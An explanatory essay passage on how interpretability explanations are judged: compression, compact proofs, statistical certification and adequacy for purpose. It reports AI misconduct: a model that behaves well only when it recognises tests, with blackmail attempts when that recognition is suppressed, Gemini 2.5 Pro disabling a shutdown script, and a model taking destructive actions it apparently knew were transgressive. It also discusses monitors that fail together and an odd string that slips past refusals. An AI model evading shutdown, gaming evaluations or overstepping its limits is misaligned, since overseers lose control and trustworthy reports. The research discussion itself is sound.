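An experiment on mice illustrates the last step. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two sides might support each other. After researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. After they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. So either side can maintain the activity alone and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the activity recovers, but not that the recovery depends on the other side.

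Hu and colleagues add that every result depends on the method of measurement, and that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were individually selective for a task, and the remaining neurons still carried information about it. A researcher who looked only for selective neurons would have missed that information. A researcher who studies single units in an artificial neural network because her tools happen to work on them can miss information in the same way.

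They also recommend returning to this choice at the end. If different networks use different components but follow the same algorithm, the algorithm may be the right level for the explanation. This makes the dispute over detail partly empirical, because researchers can find out which details vary without affecting the phenomenon. The principles don't specify how strong the evidence must be at any step, so researchers still have to decide when an explanation is good enough.

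### A microprocessor with a known design

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a brain or a trained network, so they can't easily check whether their methods would find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which Méloux and colleagues later included in their benchmark. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on microscope images to record the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

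Any student of computer engineering can learn how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. Carrying out an instruction might mean adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. So a good explanation has several levels, and most of them don't mention individual transistors.

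Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed during start-up and another did not, so it would be careless to conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

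Their other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Method | Finding | What the design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting the brightness |
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | There is physically only one type |
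| Using the past activity of one region to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | Each influences the other |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they don't reveal how the chip processes information |

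None of these methods revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy from transistors to adders. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could record everything, so lack of data was not the problem. In Hu and colleagues' terms, they found information that was present and parts that made a difference, but learned little about the parts' roles or organisation.

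The lesions revealed little partly because starting a game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording think they would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. Interpretability researchers often choose similarly narrow tasks, such as identifying the indirect object of a sentence. They can also use interchange interventions, which the study did not try. Swapping transistor states between two additions that differed in one number might have shown which transistors stored that number. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, so a method's failure on this chip doesn't prove that it would fail elsewhere.

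They expected the right structure to be reasonably easy to test if someone could guess it. The success of causal abstraction scores in the later benchmark supports this, but Méloux and colleagues had written the correct explanation of the chip themselves from what engineers already knew. For a trained network, researchers have to find the explanation before they can test it.

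## How should accuracy be weighed against simplicity?

We can usually make a candidate explanation more accurate by making it longer. "The network flips its prediction after a negation" might hold for 90% of reviews. Adding a clause about "not only" might raise this to 93%, and adding a list of memorised reviews might raise it to 100%, but the result would explain little. To decide where to stop, we need a way to compare a gain in accuracy with a loss of simplicity.

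### Dennett's bar code

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrated the problem with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. His program generated all six by the same rule, alternating ten black dots with ten white dots in each row to form five black bars. It then corrupted some of the dots at random, from 1% in the cleanest picture to 50% in the worst, where no trace of the bars remains.

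To decide whether a pattern is really there, Dennett asked how many bits it would take to send a picture. In his example, sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. We could instead send a rule for the pattern and a list of the exceptions. On his view, a pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. He based this on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

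Suppose a rule correctly predicts 1,000 bits except for a share p of them. Giving the position of each exception separately takes about 10 bits per exception, so 100 exceptions would cost 1,000 bits and the rule would save nothing. A more efficient code needs only about 1,000 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Exceptions | Cost of listing them | Longest rule that still saves space |
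|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 bits | under 919 bits |
| 10% | 469 bits | under 531 bits |
| 25% | 811 bits | under 189 bits |
| 33% | 915 bits | under 85 bits |
| 50% | 1,000 bits | none |

A rule that is right 90% of the time loses nearly half of the possible saving, because its exceptions take many bits to specify. We can also use the calculation to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. With 1,000 bits of data, reducing the exceptions from 10% to 5% saves 183 bits, so an extra clause that achieves this is worth adding if it takes fewer than 183 bits. With 10,000 bits of data, the same improvement saves about 1,826 bits and justifies a much longer clause. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the account with the smallest total length for rule and exceptions.

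Dennett thought that a description could be correct without being the shortest. He imagined two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule that often fails, while Brown has found some order in the exceptions to Jones's rule and uses a complicated one that fails only 5% of the time. If they allow for their own error rates when they accept odds, both will get rich. Brown may say that Jones mistakes pattern for noise, but Jones can answer that his rule takes less work and lets him place more bets. Which rule is better depends on how quickly they need an answer, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort they can spare.

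Dennett also thought that two interpretations could be equally accurate but disagree about which cases are exceptions. For instance, two people might read different programs into the same machine and so count different actions as errors. He held that there may be no further fact that settles which program the machine is really running.

### Is every compressible pattern real?

Some realists think Dennett asks for too little. As he describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view, patterns in people's behaviour show that they have beliefs only if the same patterns exist, with less noise, as structures in the brain. The six pictures do have a less noisy source, because the program contained the exact rule before it added the noise. Dennett replied with a picture he made by scattering black dots around five centres, then repeatedly choosing a short vertical strip at random and giving all its dots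 the majority colour. Sharp-looking bars appeared, although the process contained no rule about where a bar should begin or end.

Fodor's demand is still reasonable when a researcher claims that a network carries out the flipping rule, and not only that its verdicts match the rule.

Others find Dennett's test too generous, because we can divide any data into a rule and exceptions in endless ways. Suppose a 40-bit rule describes 1,000 bits of data with 10% exceptions, and the rule and exceptions together take 509 bits. We could also apply the rule to only the first 500 bits and list the rest, which takes about 775 bits. This description also passes the test, since it is shorter than the data. Some philosophers conclude that if any pattern in data is real, all of them are. Dennett can at least exclude patterns that don't help anyone predict. He points out that people have got rich by selling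 astrology, but not by betting on it. Excluding such patterns still leaves many useful ones.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism and proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret the system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. Putnam's reading of the rock would presumably fail, because its definitions list the rock's states one at a time and so grow longer every minute. Suñé and Martínez derive another criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

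The length of a description also depends on what it has to reproduce. *Brainchildren*, the Bactra Review's review of a collection of Dennett's essays, points out that random data become easy to compress if we only want to reproduce their statistics. An exact copy of the picture with 50% noise takes 900 bits, but the short instruction "toss a coin 900 times" produces another picture of the same kind. Dennett allows for this by saying that we sometimes care about every dot, sometimes only about the amount of noise, and sometimes about neither.

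### Counting bits in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually prefer a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that uses few dictionary entries at a time, which pushes them towards very large dictionaries. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead. They imagine using the SAE to send a layer's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The message must encode which entries are active and how strongly. If L out of D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the message is at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits long.

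The table applies this to GPT-2, with B = 7.

| What we send for each token | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The original activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| 65 active entries from a dictionary of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One entry from a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The SAE has the shortest message with either figure. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, though, because it captures only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing.

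These figures leave out the dictionary, which we need to send only once. At 8 bits per number, the SAE's dictionary would take about 154 million bits, and the shorter messages would save that many after about 39,000 tokens. The dictionary in the last row would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. Entries looked like whole digits when the dictionary was large and few entries were active, and like fragments when it was small and many were active. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs in between, whose entries resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

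Minimising description length can also make an SAE less likely to learn a separate entry for every combination of features. Suppose half of all images are blue and, independently, half contain a square. A dictionary with the entries "blue" and "square" uses an average of one entry per image, while one with "blue only", "square only" and "blue square" uses 0.75. Favouring fewer active entries therefore favours the combinations. But if we encode each entry separately, the two-entry dictionary takes 2 bits per image and the three-entry dictionary takes 2.43. If the blue images were exactly those containing a square, a single "blue square" entry would be best, at 1 bit per image.

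Ayonrinde and Jaburi say description length solves three problems for SAEs: unwanted splitting of features, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from calculations with two features and an experiment on handwritten digits.

A short code can still be unreadable, as compressed computer files are. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that we can understand each entry on its own, so that we can explain several active entries just by combining their explanations.

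Later work has applied description length to other kinds of code. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups dictionary entries that switch on together into blocks, so that a message can list blocks instead of individual entries. Specifying 20 of 2,000 entries takes about 158 bits, while specifying 10 of 1,000 two-entry blocks takes about 78. On activations from image models, descriptions were shortest with two to four entries per block. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies the idea to a network's weights instead of its activations, and looks for weight components such that each input needs only a few of them.

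### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

We can also judge an explanation by what it helps us prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each model's single attention head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copied what it attended to.

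Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues used their interpretation to design shorter proofs that skip most of the inputs. Wherever the interpretation left something unexplained, they had to assume the worst case. They tried 102 proof strategies on every model and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

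| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst of them | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the last row also relies on the finding that some parts of the model hardly vary with one of the numbers. Without that finding, the proof was about as long but guaranteed only 34.9%, so understanding the model better improved the guarantee without making the proof much longer.

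More faithful interpretations also tended to give better guarantees. Many of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being attended to. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were generally better for models where this assumption was closer to the truth. For the type with the clearest trend, the assumption's accuracy accounted for about 41% of the variation in guarantees between models.

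The models' true accuracy was over 99%, and the gap between that and a guarantee of 70% includes what the researchers couldn't prove as well as what they had misunderstood. The guarantee therefore doesn't measure how much of the interpretation is right. When the researchers simplified several parts of the model separately, each error was small. But the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the bound on the total error was far larger than the actual error, and the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. So a weak guarantee is poor evidence against an interpretation, and a strong one supports it only if the proof is also short.

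Compact proofs may help compare rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that gave conflicting explanations of the same model, which was trained on an algebraic task. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and others later showed that a more detailed explanation of such models gives a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

Until recently, someone had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to construct one from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single dictionary. The proof approximates each unit by the one dictionary entry that affects it most and treats the influence of other entries as error. In a small model that writes stories, the strongest entry accounted for, on average, 30% of the total influence on a unit.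 By penalising the other entries during training, the researchers raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. They obtained a meaningful bound for single layers of this kind, but their bounds for whole models are still too loose to guarantee anything.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of circuits, including that a circuit is minimal and that it keeps working across a continuous range of inputs. The proofs depend on neural network verification software, which can't yet handle the most advanced models.

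### A longer list of virtues

We want explanations to have other qualities besides accuracy and simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compile a longer list from Bayesian statistics and the philosophy of science. A good explanation should fit the data, make narrow predictions, be plausible given what we already know, connect separate observations, avoid contradicting itself, succeed on new data, be open to refutation and appeal to general laws. It should also be simple and "hard to vary", a phrase from the physicist David Deutsch. They consider simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary the most important qualities for choosing between explanations.

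They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. If we measure accuracy and simplicity in bits, their sum is the negative of the total length of the rule and its exceptions. A rule that gets 10% of 1,000 bits wrong would be easy to vary if adding a 30-bit clause could halve the exceptions, because the total would be 153 bits shorter even with the clause included.

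The table summarises how Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs and describing a typical one | Testable, and as simple as we like | Gives no causal steps |
| SAEs | Testable on new data, with one dictionary for a whole layer | Easy to adjust afterwards, and some entries hardly affect the output |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention | Rarely connected with other circuits or general laws |
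| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly | No known way to apply them to large models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as especially promising. But both have worked on methods in this table, Ayonrinde on SAEs and Jaburi on compact proofs, so it would be useful to see whether other researchers gave similar ratings. Compact proofs also only evaluate explanations, so researchers have to find the explanations by other means.

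Some of the virtues conflict. An explanation that covers more phenomena may become inconsistent, as happens when physicists try to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite an analysis of conspiracy theories, which often fit odd facts well and connect many events. Someone who valued only fit and connection would have to rate these theories highly, even though they need many extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence.

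Even "simple" has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. In the blue-squares example, one dictionary was simpler when measured by active entries, and the other when measured in bits.

### Is simplicity evidence?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. There is a good argument for a limited version of this claim. Suppose 1,000 bits come from coin tosses. The chance that a particular rule, chosen in advance, predicts them with no more than 10% exceptions is at most 1 in 2⁵³¹. Only 2¹⁰⁰ rules can be written in exactly 100 bits, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most 1 in 2⁴³¹. The argument no longer works for rules of 531 bits or more, the same limit as in the earlier table, because there are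 enough of them that one might fit by chance. When a rule and its exceptions are together much shorter than the data, we have strong evidence that the pattern is not a coincidence.

This argument doesn't show that a network works in the simplest way that would produce its behaviour. "Add the two numbers and take the remainder" is a short description that fits every answer of the network that learned clock arithmetic, but the network used waves to compute those answers. A researcher who looked only at the outputs and chose the simplest explanation would have got the mechanism wrong. The explanation involving waves is longer, but it is better because it also fits the network's internal activity. We should therefore compare the lengths of explanations only when they account for the same evidence.

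Simplicity can also be merely convenient. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most calculations because it is easier than Einstein's, not because they think it is closer to the truth. If Jones prefers his simple rule because it lets him place more bets, that is a good reason to use the rule, but not to think Brown's extra pattern is an illusion.

Whether one explanation is shorter than another also depends on the language we write them in. We could agree to call the noisiest of Dennett's pictures "F" and then send it as a single letter. Dennett answers that a code has to work for any picture we might need to send. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so most of their names would have to be about 900 bits long.

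This rules out inventing a short name for one's favourite explanation after seeing the data, but it still leaves many general languages. An explanation's length in any two general programming languages differs by at most a fixed amount, because we can always add a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for enormous datasets, but two explanations of a small circuit may differ by less than the length of the translator, so which one is shorter could depend on the language.

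If researchers choose a language for their explanations before they see the results, they can check each other's calculations, but they could still all choose one that suits the network badly. In a language that has words only for single directions, the circle of weekdays found in some language models looks like several separate features, whereas a language with two-dimensional blocks can treat it as one. To find out which language suits a network better, researchers could write explanations in each and test whether the shorter ones also better predict the results of new interventions.

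## When is an explanation good enough to rely on?

The best available explanation may still not be good enough to rely on. For example, a short account of when a chatbot refuses requests could be better than every alternative and still be too inaccurate for someone deciding whether to release the chatbot.

### Adequate for what?

Scientists face the same problem with climate models and laboratory animals. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not only by how accurately it represents its target. She distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use. For example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a computer model to predict whether a storm will raise the sea above a dangerous level. One correct forecast could be luck, so the model is adequate for their work only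 if they are very likely to get the right answer whenever they use it in their usual way under ordinary conditions.

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the target. Equations can be very accurate but too complex for the user to find the explanation in them, and the full trace of a network has the same problem. Inaccurate models can also be adequate. If two parts of a model have large errors that cancel out, its predictions may be excellent, but an engineer who corrected only one part would make them worse.

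One objection is that this view undervalues accuracy. Parker agrees that highly accurate models suit many purposes, but says they are not always the best tool, because people have limited time and understanding.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate scientific data when the people who produce the data are not the people who use it. Interpretability researchers divide their work similarly. A team that publishes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't test it for every purpose that someone may later have.

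### Predicting, editing and ruling out

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, and a researcher claims that it refuses exactly when its activation along a certain direction exceeds a threshold. Her rule is right for 99.9% of the requests. The 1,000 exceptions are all harmful requests that contain an odd string of characters, and the chatbot complies with them even though the activation exceeds the threshold.

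| Purpose | What she needs to know | Is 99.9% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how many of tomorrow's requests the chatbot will refuse | How well the rule works on average for similar requests | Yes |
| Stop the chatbot refusing harmless medical questions | What changing the activation does to those questions and to everything else | The figure doesn't tell her, because she changed nothing |
| Rule out compliance with harmful requests | Whether the rule holds for every request that someone might send | No, it fails every time the string appears |

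The average also depends on who sends the requests. The string appears in one request in a thousand today, but someone who learned about it could put it in every request.

Editing requires more precise knowledge than prediction does. Suppose a network stores two properties, x and y, and a researcher has found only their sum, a = x + y, and their difference, b = x − y. She can still predict x perfectly, because x = (a + b) ÷ 2. But if she raises a by 1 and leaves b alone, x and y each rise by 0.5, even if she meant to change only one of them. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a simple classifier can work with features that are mixtures of the real ones. Steering a model may require only the group of directions that carries a concept, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features. They cite studies in which edits stopped working when the prompt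 was rephrased, and in which steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) worked less well on unfamiliar inputs.

We can test a prediction about tomorrow's requests by waiting a day. Parker points out that scientists often need indirect tests for predictions about rare disasters. To test a model of how radioactive material would spread after a nuclear accident, for example, they check how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. Success in those tests is weaker evidence if the land around the reactor is hillier than the test sites.

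### What a finite number of tests supports

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* sets out what a researcher may conclude from a sample of tests. She must first name the inputs, the interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. Her claim is then about the average score over everything she has named. To estimate this average to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, she can plan on

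n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

random tests. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69.

| Margin | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 |

The formula is cautious because it works for any score between 0 and 1. If each test either passes or fails, an exact calculation can give a much tighter limit. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 3,000 random tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, while the general formula would give her a margin of 2.5 percentage points. A single failure would raise the exact limit to about 0.16%. To get the limit down to one in a million, she would need about three million tests without a failure.

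All these figures concern random draws from the inputs and interventions she named. If the odd string never appeared among them, she would learn nothing about it from even three million successful tests.

They also assume that she chose the number of tests in advance. Researchers often watch the results and stop when they look convincing, which gives them many chances to stop on a misleading result. One remedy is to share the permitted 5% chance of error among all the occasions on which she might look. After test n, she allows an error probability of

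δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

This is about 3% after the first test, 0.8% after the second and 0.3% after the third, and the total never exceeds 5% however long she continues. The intervals are therefore valid whenever she stops, but they are wider, so a margin of 0.05 now takes about 4,200 tests instead of 738.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a method based on betting to reduce the number of tests needed. To rule out a failure rate of 10%, the researcher tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that failures are rarer than that. At the largest stake the method allows, each success multiplies his money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the failure rate were 10%, these bets would be fair, and his chance of ever reaching £20 would be at most one in twenty. He reaches £20 after 62 successes in a row, and the researcher can then reject a rate of 10%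 with 95% confidence. In the paper's experiments, betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

A researcher can also test suspected failures more often without distorting the average. Suppose 1% of the named interventions look suspicious, and she spends 30% of her tests on those alone and the rest on random interventions. Suspicious ones then make up 30.7% of her tests, so she counts each as 0.01 ÷ 0.307, or about 0.03 of a test. Testing this way helps her find failures, but she may take longer to certify a good explanation.

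Picking the best of many candidates requires a further correction, because the best score in a large group is probably lucky. A researcher who tests 100 circuits can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which raises the number of tests needed per circuit from 738 to 1,659 for a fixed margin of 0.05.

### Milder and harsher interventions

The paper tests these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each explanation was a smaller network that kept some of the 512 units in one layer and was supposed to preserve the original network's behaviour. Each test swapped the values of some retained units between two images, in both the original and the smaller network, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. The table shows how often they agreed when the smaller network kept 256 units.

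| How the units were chosen | Each unit swapped with probability 10% | Each unit swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remove those that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units that can stand in for one another | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Remove units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild swaps, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement for the best of these networks, but no smaller network reached 90% with harsh swaps. The choice of how to measure disagreement made no detectable difference with mild swaps but mattered with harsh ones. In one harsh-swap case, agreement was 67% when only the final answers counted and 58% on a score based on the networks' probabilities, a difference too large to be explained by sampling.

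Which column to use depends on the purpose. Harsh swaps can create activations that no image would produce, so failures under them matter less for predicting the network's answers to ordinary images than for making large changes inside it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends reporting results for several strengths of intervention.

The other main experiment applied the recovery score, capped at 100%, to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 attention heads recovered 97% of the behaviour on average, and 357 tests were enough to certify at least 95%. But restoring just the three heads that copy the right name to the output recovered 96%. Those heads' activations came from a run in which earlier heads had already determined which name to copy, so the high score doesn't mean three heads do the whole task. The paper states that its guarantee covers the value of the score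 but not the choice of score.

### Is usefulness enough?

If how good an explanation must be depends on its purpose, perhaps researchers should judge their work only by whether it is useful. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress by results on proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

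Its leading example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in standard tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the most effective direction by comparing only two prompts. SAEs did no better, and the researchers understood very little of what else was happening in the model.

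DeepMind's team also cites its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made them better at rebuilding activations, but couldn't tell what the smaller error meant for their usefulness. It learned more by testing them on tasks. It had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs turned out to be good, however, for revealing things nobody had thought to look for.

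Sometimes the team didn't need to examine a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which leaves the programmer with no idea when it will break again. Researchers who understand why a method works are more likely to notice when a change in conditions will break it. As evidence that understanding is achievable, he points to OpenAI's weight-sparse models, in which about half a dozen attention channels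 and neurons can explain a simple behaviour, compared with a total of 1,664 channels in the heads of the indirect-object circuit. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained new models to be easier to interpret.

He also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding he and his colleagues can devise, which he thinks leaves plenty of room to measure progress. A commenter doubted that the goal was attainable, because even a perfect answer to one question about a model would require proof that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model could invalidate it.

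DeepMind's own account contains some of the best evidence against relying on usefulness alone. Several steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it might be in a test, but did not make it more likely to attempt blackmail. A researcher who checked only whether the model mentioned a test couldn't have told these vectors from the one that changed its behaviour. DeepMind also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by spotting statements like "I should lie now" and still miss a strategic liar.

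The 8% figure has a similar weakness. Subtracting the direction may have made the model treat the tests as real, or made it behave worse for some other reason. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty. Either way, the result was useful because it gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a score of 0%. If the rate had stayed at 0%, it would have been much harder to interpret, since subtracting the direction might have failed to remove the model's suspicion. A tool based on a partly wrong account is therefore less risky to rely on when it finds problems that people can check than when it finds none.

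### Internal evidence in published safety assessments

In February 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on how it tested a new model, for Claude Opus 4.6. The card describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic did this in audits of the model's behaviour and in tests for deception and sycophancy. It also estimated how often the model was aware of a test without mentioning it. The experiments measure how the model behaves after the intervention. To judge how reassuring a low rate of bad behaviour is, we would also need to know how completely the intervention removed the awareness.

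Anthropic made a more direct claim about a model's internal states in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The card's summary gives no percentage or margin of error for this claim.

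Anthropic's methods for studying an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggest what evidence might support such a claim. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of those methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the most causally important features. The feature labels included "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". If the second feature was active during a destructive action and influenced what the model did next, this would be evidence that the model had registered something about wrongdoing. It would not settle whether the model judged its own action to be wrong or expected someone else to object.

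That might be enough to decide which transcripts a person should read, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that the model never knowingly does anything wrong, because the SAE may have no feature for some kinds of wrongdoing.

Developers combine internal evidence with many behavioural tests to reach an overall verdict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* reports that Anthropic judged the model's alignment risk to be "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. For instance, the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so they may agree because they share the same assumptions. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they make the same mistakes.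 The critique adds that none of this shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### Towards worst-case guarantees

Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, describes a modest target for understanding a model, which is to detect 90% of its concepts 90% of the time. This should be helpful if developers also use other safeguards. Suppose a dangerous plan involves one concept that becomes active three times. If the tool can detect the concept and its misses are independent, it has a one in a thousand chance of missing the concept all three times. But if the concept is among the 10% that the tool can't detect, the tool will miss it however often it appears. Nanda said in the interview that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

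The proofs by Gross and colleagues account for every input, but they guarantee only the average accuracy of very small models. For larger networks, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing renormalisation, a method physicists use to describe a material without following every particle. They average over the fine detail, adjust the remaining description to compensate, and repeat, keeping track of which details still matter at larger scales.

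To guarantee that an explanation of a network is reliable, researchers would have to prove a limit on the combined effect of everything it leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out a detail whose initial effect is 0.1. If each further step of simplification multiplies that effect by 0.5, it shrinks to about 0.003 after five steps, and we can safely ignore it. If each step multiplies it by 1.5 instead, it grows to about 0.76.

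In physics, it is usually clear what counts as a larger scale because particles have positions and distances, but a network has no single obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of the text that a feature depends on, and expect that researchers may need to combine them. Researchers also need to find out which parts of a network interact closely enough to group together. The paper is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues say it may produce only a set of diagnostics for when it is safe to ignore fine detail.

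Rare dangerous behaviour would be a particularly hard test for this approach. The odd string in the chatbot example affects one request in a thousand, so a method that averaged over typical requests could easily discard it as noise. A useful guarantee would have to limit the effect of the discarded detail on every possible request, including requests designed to maximise that effect.
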